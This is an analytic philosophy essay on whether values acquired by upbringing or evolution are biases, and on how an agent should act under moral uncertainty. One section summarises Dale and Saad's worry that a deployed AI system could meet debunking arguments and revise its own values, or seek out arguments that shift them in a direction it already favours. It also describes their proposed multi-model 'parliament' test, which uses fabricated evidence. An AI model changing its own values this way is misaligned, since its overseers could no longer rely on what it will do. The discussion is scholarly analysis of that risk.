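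Roger White suspects that a belief's origin is not in itself a reason to doubt it, and that what really bothers Cohen is that other intelligent people disagree with him. Vavova answers that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out about the brainwashing would still have a reason to doubt the belief.

Vavova herself thinks an irrelevant influence matters when it gives someone good independent reason to think she is mistaken. The reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or her arguments for it. In Vavova's example, the subjects of an experiment read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly people, and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then reveal that they subliminally primed half the subjects to read the data that way. A subject can't argue that she must have been in the other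 half because pets do help. She has to start from her 50% chance of having been primed, and adjust her confidence accordingly.

Vavova thinks Cohen's real situation looks similar. Leaving the distinction itself aside, he thought the two universities were equally good at training philosophers. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, one of them has been misleading its students, and he has no independent reason to think it was Harvard. By the same reasoning, if there is a correct weight and the two towns are equally good places to learn it, Ana and Ben should both become less confident in their own weights. If there is no correct weight, neither town need have misled anyone.

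Martijn Boot's essay, also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, cites two writers who drew more sweeping conclusions. Montaigne recommended suspending judgement, and Barry thought the evidence favoured scepticism, since centuries of effort had convinced so few people who weren't already inclined to agree. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes milder "gray cases", in which learning about the origin of a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. It can still give the person a practical reason to act, presumably by looking into the matter further. If Ana is a realist, this is probably the least she should take from learning about her upbringing.

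### Evolution and moral truth

Upbringing may explain why Ana and Ben differ, and evolution may explain much of what they share, including their concern for children and dislike of pain. Debunking arguments use such explanations to challenge whether a belief is justified. Dale and Saad (2024) give an example, inspired by Richard Joyce, in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she was given a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she is no longer justified in holding it.

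The best-known argument of this kind about values is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, and that realists must say how this influence relates to the evaluative truths they believe in. If there is no relation, people's values could have ended up near the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, realists have to claim that selection favoured ancestors who grasped these truths. But a simpler explanation is that parents who cared about their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not caring about children is good.

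Street concludes that realism is wrong, not that people should distrust their values. She also concludes that antirealist theories can accept the nonrational causes of people's values without conflict. Anyone who uses her argument to show that Ana is biased therefore has to keep the realism that Street rejects, and has to explain why the argument doesn't show that Ben is biased too.

Some realists have tried to defend one side of the dilemma. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail, so realists can accept that there is a relation. Berker's handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, which is that if Street's argument refutes realism about what people have reason to do, it also refutes realism about what they have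 reason to believe. Supporters of this reply think it is crazy to say that a person's reasons for belief depend on her attitudes.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, instead considers what follows if a particular normative claim, such as that pain is bad, is true and what follows if it is false. If pain is bad, selection has led people towards a truth by making them dislike it, even if it did so for other reasons. If pain is not bad, people are badly wrong about value, and the realist can accept that selection led them away from the truth. Skarsaune argues that the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about in either case.

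To know that evolution has led people away from the moral truth, one has to assume something about what that truth is, just as one has to know where Bermuda is to tell whether the wind is blowing a boat off course. Street could answer that there are so many possible sets of values that an unguided process would almost certainly miss the right one. But this answer also relies on a large evaluative assumption, that every possible set is about equally likely to be right. Valuing cruelty for its own sake would then be about as likely to be right, at the outset, as valuing kindness.

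More limited arguments openly rely on some values to criticise others. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone, and François Jaquet, who traces our favouring humans over other animals to tribalism. Someone could make a similar argument against Ana, since loyalty to a group presumably helped her ancestors survive. That might remove a reason for trusting the weight of 3, but moving to a weight of 1 requires the further assumption that equal weights are the default and need no justification of their own. Dale and Saad also warn that the argument from tribalism, carried too far, could discredit warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

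### Debunking and the values of AI systems

Dale and Saad mainly discuss what debunking arguments imply for the choice of values that AI systems should act on. A developer might choose people's preferences, the result of a procedure such as a vote, a particular moral principle, or whatever the true moral theory turns out to be. Debunking arguments can affect all of these. People may prefer systems that take the origins of values into account. An argument against tribal attitudes might be grounds for excluding some people's preferences from a vote, or for including beings that a prejudiced rule had left out. The most ambitious arguments apply even if the developer aims at the true theory without saying what it is, because the judgement that a system should follow the true theory is itself a value judgement.

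They don't claim that these arguments are sound, but even an unsound argument could lower a designer's reasonable confidence in her values or cause a system to change its own. Nor do they think that developers would be completely safe if moral facts depended on people's attitudes. If the moral facts are whatever people's attitudes would settle on after fully informed reflection, and certain facts about evolution would then lead someone to stop believing that it is always wrong to waste food, those facts would count against the belief. On an idealising subjectivist view, Ana's upbringing would likewise count against her weight if learning about it would lead her idealised self to drop the weight.

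Dale and Saad worry that a capable AI system will come across these arguments after its release. Removing the relevant premises from its training data would be very hard and might damage its reasoning about other things. Training it to accept only the good arguments is also risky, since it might learn to accept bad ones or to seek out arguments that would change its values in a direction it already preferred. It could also apply the same kind of argument to its own values, because humans shaped them and often influence the values of others in ways that have little to do with truth.

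They recommend erring on the side of too little change in values, because a mistaken change could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't by itself make a dangerous system safe. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree. In a toy version, three copies of GPT-4 would speak as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common sense. Researchers would show them fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with moral facts. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical, and a single vote against would be enough to save the person.

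Dale and Saad describe this test but report no results, and they concede that the approach would suit tasks such as highway driving poorly, where inaction is dangerous. Their case for caution is reasonable, but it rests on the harm that mistakes can do, so it doesn't help to decide whether an accidental value is a bias. A system that began with Ana's weight would tend to keep that weight.

### Hanson's pre-rationality

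Robin Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) makes the worry about origins precise for beliefs. It starts from the standard model of a rational agent, in which a set Ω contains every possible state of the world. Each agent i has a prior p_i, which gives a probability to every state, and the agent changes its beliefs only by conditioning on new information. In this model every agent knows every agent's prior for certain, so none can ask how likely it was to have been given a different one.

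Hanson therefore puts the model inside a larger one. A state of the larger model is a pair (ω, p), where ω is an ordinary state and p = (p_1, …, p_N) says which agent has which prior. Agent i also has a pre-prior q_i, a probability distribution over these pairs. It represents what the agent would believe before finding out which priors nature had handed out. Pre-rationality is the condition that, for every event E and every assignment of priors that the agent considers possible,

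q_i(E | p_1, p_2, …, p_N) = p_i(E).

In other words, the agent's prior should be what it would get by starting from its pre-prior and learning who received which prior. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

The main result follows from the right-hand side of the equation, which contains only agent i's own prior. If somebody else's prior changes while p_i stays the same, neither side can change. So once agent i takes its own prior into account, learning anyone else's prior must not change how likely it thinks E is. But if p_i(E) changes, the left-hand side must change with it, so the agent must believe that its own prior would have favoured E more only in situations where E was more likely.

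Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. To put numbers on it, let E be the event that it is infinite, and suppose that each astronomer could have received a prior of 0.8 or 0.4 for E. The four combinations are equally likely in both astronomers' pre-priors. Pre-rationality then requires the following probabilities for E:

| First astronomer's prior | Second astronomer's prior | E in the first one's pre-prior | E in the second one's pre-prior |
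|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Averaged over the four rows, the first astronomer's pre-prior gives E a probability of 0.6. By Bayes' rule, he must think he had a 2/3 chance of receiving the prior of 0.8 if the universe is infinite (0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6), but only a 1/4 chance if it is finite (0.5 × 0.2 / 0.4). He must also think his colleague's chance of receiving 0.8 was 1/2 in either case. She must believe the same with the roles reversed. They can keep their different priors only by disagreeing about where those priors came from.

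Suppose they agree that their priors came from a genetic lottery that had nothing to do with cosmology. Swapping the two priors shouldn't affect the probability that the universe is infinite, so E must be equally likely in the second and third rows. But pre-rationality makes its probability 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other. The contradiction disappears only if the two priors give E the same probability, and the condition doesn't determine what that probability should be.

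Hanson thinks the usual scientific accounts of where people's inclinations come from are like the lottery. If there were a gene for optimism, nobody would inherit it because optimism was warranted, and a sister's gene would be no worse a guide than one's own. Children who copy the adults around them are in a similar position. Since people learn about genetics only after they have formed beliefs, he allows the agent to take such background knowledge B into account on both sides:

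q_i(E | p_1, …, p_N, B) = p_i(E | B).

In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson writes that an agent with an unusual prior has to believe "my prior had special origins". If a person learned that someone had put a probe into her brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed her prior, he adds, she would probably want to undo the change. His larger aim is to show that honest people shouldn't knowingly disagree. Robert Aumann's theorem on disagreement supports that conclusion only if their priors are the same.

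### Does the condition bind anyone?

A LessWrong page, *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, explains pre-rationality with an AI system whose drunk programmer set its level of optimism. On learning this, the system should come to agree with the versions of itself that could have had different settings. Wei Dai, who has written on LessWrong about Hanson's paper, doubts that rationality requires this. Abram Demski's *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses Dai's example of a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will expect other coins to land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. A robot that starts with 2/3 knows that the programmer's toss doesn't affect any other coin, so it thinks heads would still have had a probability of 2/3 if the toss had gone the other way. Pre-rationality requires it to say 1/3, so the robot isn't pre-rational, even though it breaks no law of probability.

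Dai took this to show that pre-rational agents must think a rational process created them. Demski instead reads Hanson as saying that the robot should notice that part of its prior came from a random toss and correct for it, after which it would be pre-rational. Demski agrees that something is wrong with a robot that doesn't do this, but complains that Hanson never says how to make the correction, or why a robot that trusts its prior would want to.

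He also doubts that the pre-prior can have any authority. No agent has ever been in the position it describes, so it isn't clear why anyone should care about being consistent with it. He does think the idea makes sense for a robot designed to repair its beliefs when it sees evidence that cosmic rays have damaged them. That robot can use information about where its beliefs came from, but only because enough of it is undamaged to do the repair.

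Hanson replies to these complaints that a complete procedure for becoming rational is too much to ask for, and that he was only adding one constraint to the list. Demski partly accepts this. When John Nash introduced his idea of equilibrium in games, nobody could fairly have demanded a full theory of how players reach one. But Demski thinks it will count against the condition if agents turn out to have no way to become pre-rational.

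A more basic disagreement is about whether a flawed origin needs correcting at all. Demski ascribes to Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that justification has to stop somewhere and no belief rests on an endless chain of unbiased steps, so an agent shouldn't give up its prior just because a biased process helped create it. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a flawless origin for every belief, but it doesn't show that origins never matter. It would be a poor reason for the robot with cosmic-ray damage to leave that damage uncorrected.

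A commenter on Demski's post adds that justification can be circular. People trust their senses partly because evolution favoured accurate ones, and they believe in evolution because of evidence from their senses. This circular justification offers some reassurance about eyesight, since animals that misjudge cliff edges tend to die. If Street is right, realists have no similar explanation of how selection would have worked against giving compatriots the wrong weight.

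### The same condition for values

Dai also asked why Hanson's condition should apply only to beliefs. Genes and upbringing shape people's values as well as their priors. If an agent should reason as though it had learned its prior from nature, perhaps it should treat its utility function the same way.

Extended to values, the condition requires every possible version of the agent to have the beliefs and values of a single pre-agent who learns which prior and which utility function nature has assigned. When the pre-agent learns the assigned utility function, u, its probabilities may change, but its own utility function, v, stays the same, because utility functions don't update on information. The actual agent can match the pre-agent only if u = v. This has to hold for every u that nature might have assigned, so all the possible versions must have the same values. Ana has a weight of 3 but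 would have had a weight of 1 in Ben's town, so the pre-agent would need both weights to match both versions of her.

This is stricter than the condition on priors. The astronomers could keep different priors by claiming special origins for them, but Ana couldn't keep a value that another version of her lacked, however special its origin. Dai thought this result looked like a reduction to absurdity of pre-rationality, unless somebody could explain why the condition should apply only to beliefs. He didn't recommend that people give up all such values.

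Hanson agreed that people should consider information about where their preferences came from, but he didn't see why it followed that everyone should have the same preferences. He said that one can write a similar condition for values, but that it is much less clear why anyone should satisfy it. Beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't vary when only the agent changes, but values are about the agent, so it seems reasonable for them to vary with the agent.

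Dai wasn't convinced that the line between what is about the world and what is about the agent falls exactly between priors and utilities. Nothing in the model requires it to fall there, because a choice depends on probability multiplied by utility. Suppose someone values everyone equally but thinks that aid sent abroad has only a 1 in 3 chance of arriving. If she can help either 10 compatriots or 20 foreigners, she compares 10 with 20/3 and helps the compatriots. She would make the same choice as Ana whatever the numbers. Hanson accepts that such trade-offs are possible, but denies that this makes probabilities and utilities interchangeable. Saying that aid is unlikely to arrive is different from saying that its arrival matters less.

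He seems right about these two women. The pessimist would have to explain how she could have learned anything about shipping from her upbringing, while Ana has made no claim about shipping. Demski similarly thinks that if two people found that their beliefs differed only because of genetic chance, they could reasonably do something like averaging them, but he doesn't think they should do the same with their values. He admits that the distinction is fuzzy.

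### Keeping the world fixed

Hanson's reply suggests a test for Ana's weight, which is to ask whether the attitude should change if the agent were different but the world stayed the same. An astronomer's upbringing doesn't affect the size of the universe, so he has a problem if his estimate of that size depends on his upbringing. Ana might also have liked different food if she had been raised differently, but this doesn't make her present taste a mistake.

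Ana doesn't regard her weight as a taste, though. She thinks that citizens should put their compatriots first even in the world where she grew up in Ben's town and would have denied it. If moral realism is true, this is a claim about a fact, and Hanson's model can treat "the correct weight is 3" as an event. Ana's credence in it is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.4, so she is in the same position as the astronomers. She can't keep her 0.8 while he keeps his 0.4 unless she has some reason to think that her town was better than his at discovering moral facts. The analogy with priors therefore holds here. It gives as much reason to doubt Ben's confidence as Ana's, but it doesn't settle whether the weight itself is too high.

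If there is no moral fact, Ana can still say that the version of her from Ben's town would have had worse values, and that version would say the same about her. They judge by different standards, and neither has to claim that her upbringing gave her special access to anything. Ana might also want not to have values she acquired by accident. The weight would then be a bias by her own standard, but so would nearly all her other values, including that wish.

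Suppose that a few minutes ago a brain probe, as in Hanson's example, raised the weight Ana gives to compatriots from 1 to 3. Her new weight gives her no reason to reverse the change, because by that weight, going back to 1 would mean helping the wrong group. If the probe had instead changed her estimate of the size of the universe, her wish to be accurate would give her a reason to reverse the change.

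She might still want the reversal because she objects to strangers altering her mind. But that objection relies on another of her values, which she probably got from her parents, so she would have to explain why the probe's influence is worse than theirs. She could plausibly answer that she has had years to examine what her parents taught her and no time to examine what the probe did. Cohen, however, was worried about convictions that had already survived such examination.

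## How should an agent act if its own ultimate values may be mistaken?

Suppose Ana decides that the accidents of her upbringing do give her a reason for doubt. She assigns a credence of 0.6 to her own weighting, which counts compatriots three times as much as foreigners, and 0.4 to Ben's equal weighting. If there is no correct weight, these numbers can at best describe a divided commitment. She still has to choose between helping 10 compatriots and helping 20 foreigners, and she may never be certain which is right.

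### The likelier view or the average

Ana could act on whichever view she finds most likely. She would then help the compatriots whenever p, her credence in her own weighting, is above 0.5. But the stakes make no difference under this rule. If there were 29 foreigners, helping the compatriots would be slightly better on her own weighting (30 against 29) and far worse on equal weighting (10 against 29). At p = 0.6, she would still help the compatriots.

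The rule's result also depends on how finely she divides up the possibilities. Suppose she has a credence of 0.4 in a weight of 3, 0.3 in a weight of 1.5 and 0.3 in a weight of 1. On the likeliest view she should help the compatriots, yet she is 60% confident that helping the 20 foreigners is right, because it is right on both of the other views. She could avoid this problem by choosing the option most likely to be right, but she would still be ignoring how much is at stake.

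MacAskill and colleagues defend a different default rule, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The agent works this out on each moral view and takes an average, weighted by her credences:

EC(A) = Σ P(T) × CW_T(A), summed over all the moral views T.

Here P(T) is her credence in view T, and CW_T(A) is how choiceworthy option A would be if T were correct. She picks the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighted by her credences. People reason in much the same way when they wear a seatbelt without expecting a crash.

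*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who could give money to relatives or to a malaria charity. The winner has a credence of 0.6 in a view that favours family, which scores the relatives at 60 and the charity at 40. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view, which scores the relatives at 10 and the charity at 1,000. Weighted by her credences, the charity's total is 424 and the relatives' is 40, so the charity scores higher even though she thinks the view that favours family is more likely to be correct.

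### Which unit?

That calculation makes sense only if the 60 and the 1,000 are in the same unit. In Ana's case, there are at least two natural ways to choose that unit. A benefit to a foreigner could count as 1 on both views, so that a benefit to a compatriot counts as more than 1 on her own weighting. Or a benefit to a compatriot could count as 1 on both views, so that a benefit to a foreigner counts as less than 1 on her own weighting.

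| Benefit that counts as 1 on both views | Expected value of helping the compatriots | Expected value of helping the foreigners | Ana helps the compatriots if |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a foreigner | 30p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 20p | 20p + 20(1 − p) = 20 | p > 0.5 |
| To a compatriot | 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 | (20/3)p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − (40/3)p | p > 0.75 |

At p = 0.6, the first unit favours the compatriots by 22 to 20, and the second favours the foreigners by 12 to 10.

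Ana can't work out which unit to use from her credences, because they measure how likely each view is to be correct, not how much would be at stake if it were. She can't work it out from the scores within each view either. As MacAskill and colleagues explain, multiplying all of a view's scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, gives another description of the same view. Ana's weighting is the same whether her options score 30 and 20 or 10 and 6.67. Suppose a benefit to a foreigner counts for 1 on equal weighting and k on Ana's weighting. She then helps the compatriots when p is above 1/(1 + k), so varying k can produce any threshold between 0 and 1.

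Averaging the two units in the table doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which view's scale is held fixed. Suppose Ana thinks the two units are equally likely to be right. If she fixes the scale of equal weighting, helping the compatriots loses 10 on that view and gains either 10 or 10/3 on her own, an average of 20/3, so the threshold is 0.6. But she could just as well fix the scale of her own weighting. The gain is then always 10 and the loss is either 10 or 30, an average of 20, so the threshold is 2/3.

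Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, proposes basing such comparisons on the content of the views, including whatever explains their scores. Ana might think that citizens owe each other something beyond what they owe everybody. A benefit to a foreigner should then count the same on both views, and the threshold is 0.5. Or she might think that people's claims on her shrink with social distance, in which case the benefit to a compatriot stays fixed and the threshold is 0.75. This approach is promising because it replaces an arbitrary choice with a question about what Ana believes. She may not have an answer, though, and Tarsney allows that the content of some views may not provide a comparison. Makins notes a further difficulty when views are about different kinds of value, such as welfare and rights, but this doesn't affect Ana because both her views are about benefits to people.

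The choice of unit also matters less when much more is at stake on one weighting than on the other. With 29 foreigners, helping the compatriots is better by 1 on Ana's weighting but worse by 19 on equal weighting. At p = 0.6, the average would favour the compatriots only if k were above about 12.7.

### Bargains and votes

Another approach avoids a common unit and gives each moral view influence in proportion to its probability. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an imaginary parliament that does this in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, a blog post about his work with Toby Ord. Each view sends delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what they decide.

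Ana's parliament has 60 delegates for her own weighting and 40 for equal weighting. If the only decision is between helping 10 compatriots and helping 20 foreigners, the two groups have nothing to trade and the 60 win. But suppose Ana faces two decisions, one between 10 compatriots and 11 foreigners and another between 10 compatriots and 29 foreigners. The majority has 19 at stake in the first decision (30 less 11) and only 1 in the second, while the minority has 1 at stake in the first and 19 in the second. The two groups can agree to help the compatriots in the first and the foreigners in the second.

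A majority that knew it could win both votes would have no reason to make this deal. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes, although in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Without a deal, the majority expects 0.6 × (19 + 1) = 12 by its own count and the minority expects 0.4 × (1 + 19) = 8 by its own, while the deal gives each of them 19. Each side compares only its own stakes, so nobody has to convert one view's units into another's.

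Bostrom says the parliament metaphor is roughly right but admits that it is under-determined. Delegates with many decisions to trade could make many different deals, and the description of the parliament doesn't specify which one they would reach.

Variance voting is more definite. It rescales each view's scores to have the same spread across the options, then averages them using the agent's credences. If Ana rescales over this choice alone, the gap between helping 10 compatriots and helping 20 foreigners becomes equally large on both views, so she follows the likelier one. But if she could also help nobody, which scores 0 on both views, the scores for compatriots, foreigners and nobody are 30, 20 and 0 on her own weighting (standard deviation about 12.5) and 10, 20 and 0 on equal weighting (about 8.2). Dividing by the standard deviations turns the gap of 10 into 0.80 on her weighting and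 1.22 on equal weighting. At p = 0.6, she now helps the foreigners, since 0.4 × 1.22 is slightly more than 0.6 × 0.80. Adding an option that she would never take on either view has switched her choice from the compatriots to the foreigners.

### Experiments with simulated agents

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman 2021, first released in 2020) turned rules like these into algorithms. Ecoffet and Lehman used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A utilitarian score counted everyone harmed, while a deontological score counted only harm that the agent caused. The researchers themselves set the credence in each theory. They rejected a simple average of the scores because a theory scored in "micro-utils" would gain undue weight over one scored in "utils".

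Their first alternative, Nash voting, gave each theory the same budget of votes and weighted those votes by the agent's credence in the theory. A separate learner for each theory decided how to use its votes. When the agent faced a single choice to divert the trolley or not, neither learner had any reason to save votes, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. The number of people mattered when the agent faced two such choices in a row without knowing the stakes of the second in advance.

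Nash voting also failed to compromise in another version, where the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. Pushing the man was best on the utilitarian score and worst on the deontological one. Doing nothing was best on the deontological score, and diverting the trolley was a middle course. Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley, whereas variance voting did so when the credences were fairly close.

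But variance voting had the same flaw as in Ana's case. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. The agent never chose it, yet adding it often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, because it widened the spread of utilitarian scores more than that of deontological scores. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that a voting system with no element of chance can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter is a dictator. Ecoffet and Lehman concluded that different rules might suit different situations. Since they chose the scores and credences themselves, their experiments show how the rules behave, but not which rule an uncertain person ought to follow.

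The weak Pareto principle states that an agent should prefer one option to another if it is better on every theory. Maximising expected choiceworthiness satisfies this principle as long as the agent's credences in the theories are the same for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025) prove in *Accounting for Context* that it can violate the principle when those credences vary between options.

Szabo and Modgil imagine a robot in a burning hospital that can save either a store of scarce insulin or a patient. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in a utilitarian theory on which saving the insulin scores 1 and saving the patient scores 0. It has a credence of 0.4 in another, which also includes rules such as saving lives where possible, and on which the scores are 4 and 3. The insulin scores higher on both theories, and its average weighted by credence is also higher, at 2.2 to 1.2. But the robot has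 too little computing power to predict consequences reliably, so Szabo and Modgil lower the credence in any theory that relies on such predictions. For saving the insulin, both theories rely on them equally, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For saving the patient, the second theory can use its simple rule instead, so the credences become about 0.13 and 0.87. This raises the average for saving the patient to 2.61, above the insulin's 2.2, and the robot saves the patient.

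Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined group. They don't consider it a defect. Their example shows that a robot should take its own limits into account, but whether a moral theory is true doesn't depend on which room the robot is assessing. It seems better to treat the unreliable predictions as uncertainty about what will happen, and to keep one credence for each theory. The robot might still save the patient, because it can't be sure that anyone will need the insulin.

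### Where do Ana's own values come in?

All the rules so far treat Ana's weighting as a hypothesis that might be correct, and give it more authority than Ben's only because it has higher credence. Her attachment to her compatriots doesn't otherwise affect the result. If p fell to 0.4 while her attachment stayed the same, averaging with either unit from the table would have her help the foreigners.

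Her attachment might still affect p, as evidence. A realist could argue that people notice what they owe their compatriots by caring about them. But the attachment can raise p only if she has reason to think such feelings track moral truth, and the accidents of her upbringing gave her a reason to doubt that. If she already counted the attachment when she set p at 0.6, she shouldn't count it again when she chooses.

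Makins wants the agent's desires to have a separate role. He uses the name "Analogical View" for the idea that people should handle moral uncertainty as they handle uncertainty about facts. He accepts the idea, but he thinks its defenders have left out something that ordinary decision theory includes, which is what the agent wants. He would replace each view's scores with the strength of the agent's own desires on the supposition that the view is correct:

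ED(A) = Σ P(T) × d(A|T), summed over all the moral views T.

Here d(A|T) is how much she would want A, all things considered, supposing that T were true. Suppose that when Ana imagines her own weighting is correct, her desires match it: 30 for helping the compatriots and 20 for helping the foreigners. When she imagines that equal weighting is correct, she still feels some loyalty, and her desires are 15 for helping the compatriots and 20 for helping the foreigners. She then helps the compatriots if 30p + 15(1 − p) is more than 20, which holds when p is above 1/3. At p = 0.4 she would help them even though she thinks this is probably wrong.

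Makins accepts such results. He is describing instrumental rationality, or how well people's choices serve their ends, and thinks a person can be rational in this sense while deserving moral criticism. His proposal would also give Ana a common unit, since all the numbers measure the strength of her own desires. The philosopher Richard Bradley has doubted that people can compare desires across different suppositions. Makins replies that they do this easily when they want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains.

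This is a reasonable account of how Ana could act on everything she cares about, but it is less useful to someone who suspects that her attachments are biases, because those attachments help to determine how much it matters whether they are mistaken. If Ana would want to help the compatriots even supposing that equal weighting were correct, the rule has her help them whatever p is. A more conscientious Ana would want her desires to reflect how much is really at stake on each view, but she didn't know that when she was looking for a unit. Unlike Makins, Tarsney holds that what it is rational to do depends on the agent's beliefs about the value of her options, regardless of what she wants. His approach suits Ana's doubt better, though it gives her attachment no weight of its own.

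### Does moral uncertainty matter at all?

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that an agent's moral credences usually make no difference to what she ought to do. In one of her examples, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is a cure, but it is poison. Given her beliefs, Anne did what she should have done, so she isn't to blame. If moral credences worked the same way, a person who was certain of a false moral view should act on it, and would be blameless too. Harman thinks this is plainly wrong. Max, for example, belongs to a Mafia family and sincerely believes loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its business. He knows he is killing innocent people, and Harman thinks that is enough to make him blameworthy.

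Harman also gives a case in which hedging seems to lead to the wrong choice. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother, and is 90% sure that he should. But he has been listening to speeches claiming that it is gravely wrong to teach women to drive, and he gives this view 10% credence. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, averaging the two views, weighted by his credence in each, favours breaking his promise. Harman thinks Bob should teach his daughter, and that his daughter could reasonably resent him if he refused.

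Defenders of hedging often appeal to cases like that of Bernard, a slaveholder who is 90% sure that he must beat slaves who disobey him and 10% sure that beating them is deeply wrong. Surely, they say, he should refrain. Harman agrees that he should, but says the reason is that he knows he would be beating captive people, which is in fact wrong. By the same reasoning, Ana should help the foreigners if equal weighting is correct and the compatriots if her own weighting is correct, whether p is 0.6 or 0.1.

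Few people will want to accept that Max is blameless, so a better reply is to separate blame from rationality. MacAskill and colleagues call an option appropriate if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would prefer it. Max's choice could be appropriate in this sense, and others should still blame him for it because he cares so little about the people he kills. Harman expects roughly this reply, and answers that it makes claims about hedging uninteresting, like claims about what someone should believe if she ignored most of her evidence. The comparison seems unfair, since a rule for Ana can take account of everything she believes, including the facts about the 30 people.

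Ana also can't use the instruction to follow the correct weight until she forms a view about which weight is correct. Harman could answer that a standard may apply to people who can't use it. This seems right, and it means that careful hedging doesn't guarantee that Ana acts well or escapes blame. But she can still reasonably ask what to do while she is unsure.

### Extreme views

Bob's case also illustrates a general problem with averaging. A view that an agent thinks is almost certainly false can still determine what she does if its stakes are high enough. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.001 in a view on which passing over compatriots is a kind of treason, with a score of −1,000,000. This view alone takes 1,000 off the expected value of helping the foreigners. On each of her other two views, the options differ by at most 10, so the treason view determines which option has the higher expected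 value. This problem is known as fanaticism or swamping. With infinite scores, the average may not exist, since an option could be infinitely good on one view and infinitely bad on another.

This is a serious worry for anyone who advises people to stay uncertain about their ultimate values, because someone who takes the advice will probably keep at least a little credence in some very strange views. But as Makins observes, the problem comes from the same feature that makes averaging attractive. A rule that counts a small chance of serious wrongdoing against eating meat will also count an even smaller chance if the supposed wrong is grave enough.

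Makins replies that Ana need not desire anything a million times more strongly because she is imagining a view on which it matters a million times more. On his proposal, extreme views determine her choices only if her own desires are extreme. This solves the problem, but it also lets her ignore a view on which a great deal really is at stake. In Bostrom's parliament, the treason view would have one delegate in a thousand, who could win concessions on the issues that matter most to that view but couldn't control every decision. The figure of −1,000,000 also assumes a unit shared with Ana's other views, so she should ask what justifies that unit before relying on the figure.

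### Uncertainty about the rule

Ana may be as unsure about these rules as she is about her values. At p = 0.6, she helps the compatriots if she follows the likelier view, but helps the foreigners if she takes the average with a compatriot's benefit held fixed. To choose between these rules, she seems to need a further rule, which she could doubt as well. Tarsney turns the regress into an argument:

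1. Suppose that a rule binds an agent only to the extent that she believes in it. If she is unsure between rules that conflict, she must then take all of them into account.
2. To do that, she needs a higher-level rule.
3. A rational agent is never completely certain of any substantial rule, so there will be conflicting rules at the higher level too.
4. She would therefore have to use an infinite series of rules.
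5. Nobody is required to do that, so at least one rule must bind her whether or not she believes in it.

One way to resist is to hope that the rules eventually agree about what to do. They sometimes agree from the start. If Ana could help either 10 compatriots or 50 foreigners, helping the foreigners would be better on both weightings, so she wouldn't need to choose between following the more likely view and taking an average. But Tarsney sees no reason to expect agreement in general, because at every level some possible rule will conflict with the others.

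Uncertainty about the rule can also come from the moral views themselves. Tarsney describes George, who has a credence of 0.3 in a risk-neutral moral view and 0.7 in a risk-averse one. His first option scores 250 on the risk-neutral view and 50 on the risk-averse one, while his second scores 100 on both. Averaging the scores, weighted by credence, favours the first option by 110 to 100. If George instead averages the square roots of the scores, as the risk-averse view recommends, the second option wins by 10 to 9.69. Whichever average he uses, he seems to assume an answer to the question he is unsure about, which is whether to be averse to risk.

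The philosopher Brian Weatherson uses the regress to support a position like Harman's, on which morality itself binds people whatever they believe about it. Tarsney thinks a much weaker conclusion is enough. On this view, only one rule binds Ana regardless of her beliefs, which is roughly that she should act on what she believes about the value of her options. The other rules are rough methods for working out what that rule requires, and she can use one without being certain of it.

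People with limited time still can't examine every method, so Tarsney adds that they may stop when the downsides of more thought would probably outweigh the benefits. For Ana, the downsides include any harm the delay does to the 30 people who need her help. This is sensible advice about when to stop, but with p at 0.6 she may well reach the stopping point without having settled on a unit.

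## Would agents who treated their values as biases come to agree?

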